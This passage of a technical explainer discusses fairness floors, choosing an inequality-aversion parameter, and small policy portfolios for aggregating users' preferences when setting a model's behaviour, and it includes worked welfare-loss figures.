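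A uniform floor, however, lets a single user sharply raise the loss. If one more user accepts only a third response, that response also needs 20%, and the loss rises from 11.4% to 31.1%. If six responses each need 20%, no policy can meet the floor. Tying each group's guarantee to its size avoids this. Guaranteeing each group two-thirds of its share still gives the 30 users about 20%, but gives the new user less than 1%.

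The right floor depends on its purpose. A developer who wants people to keep using the model could set it at what they would get elsewhere. A developer who wants to respect equal claims to influence has a reason to set it at the group's full share.

### Choosing α from two curves

Bertsimas and colleagues propose choosing the inequality-aversion setting α by comparing two losses. One is the loss in total welfare. The other, which they call the price of efficiency, is the fraction of the highest possible minimum utility that the worst-off person loses. In the two-group case, p/(1 − p) equals (70/30)^(1/α), which gives these results:

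| α | Probability of b | Loss in total welfare | Loss to the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 8.9% | 69.0% |
| 1 (Nash) | 30.0% | 17.1% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 39.6% | 22.6% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 24.6% | 14.0% |
| Max-min | 50.0% | 28.6% | 0% |

A developer who will accept at most a 20% loss in total welfare can raise α to about 1.4, while one who will accept at most a 20% loss to the worst-off needs an α of at least 2.1. The two losses are equal at an α of about 1.9.

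Bertsimas and colleagues use worst-case curves instead. For four parties, they suggest an α of about 1 to limit the loss in the total to 20%, about 3 to limit the loss to the worst-off to 20%, and 2 to balance the two losses. Their formula implies a lower α for the first limit, because the worst-case loss in the total is 20% at an α of about 0.6 and 25% at α = 1. They prefer worst cases because parties would argue about which past data to use, and because past data may be a poor guide to an unprecedented shock.

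That approach fails for a large population. With n users, the worst-case loss to the worst-off is 1 − Θ(n^(−1/α)). At α = 2, the worst-off user is guaranteed about 68% of the highest possible minimum with four users, 18% with 100 and 0.2% with a million. The worst-case loss in total welfare also approaches 100%, so the worst-case curves no longer help in choosing α. A developer with many users has to draw the curves from estimated preferences instead, and should check whether different samples of people lead to a different α.

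### Offering a small portfolio

Decision-makers may find it easier to choose between actual policies than to choose α. Kim, Moondra and colleagues construct a small portfolio of policies that covers the whole range from the utilitarian rule to the max-min rule. For every rule in that range, at least one policy in the portfolio must achieve a stated fraction of the best possible welfare score. The score is a generalised mean of people's utilities, which is the ordinary average for the utilitarian rule, the geometric mean for the Nash rule and the minimum for the max-min rule.

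The method starts near the max-min end. It finds the best policy there, searches for the furthest setting at which that policy is still good enough, and starts again from that point. The number of policies needed depends on the required fraction and on the ratio of the highest reward to the lowest, but its upper limit does not grow with the number of people.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues tested this method on a simulated taxi service, aid after a simulated disaster, and a health programme for mothers in India. In the disaster problem, a single policy achieved at least 71% of the best score at every setting they checked, a set of two achieved 90%, and a set of four achieved 99.8%. In the health programme, a set of two achieved 98%. A version that solved the training problem only twice, instead of seven times, achieved 94%. None of these tests involved a language model, and the researchers chose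 from policies they had already trained.

In the 70/30 case, a single policy that gives b 39% of the time achieves at least 78% of the best score at every setting. Using two policies, one that always gives a and one that gives b 45% of the time, raises this to about 88%. Decision-makers would then choose between a total welfare of 70 with nothing for the minority and a total of 52 with 0.45 for each minority member.

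A portfolio covers only the family of rules it was built for. *Balancing Notions of Equity* (2023) constructs scheduling problems in which two solutions are enough for one family of fairness objectives, but a broader family needs more and more solutions as the number of machines grows.

A policy can also score close to the best and still differ from it in ways that matter to users. The policy that gives b 45% achieves 95% of the best Nash score, but it gives the minority 50% more than the Nash rule does. Decision-makers therefore need to see what each group would get. In the health programme, for example, the researchers plotted the results of three policies by age and education.
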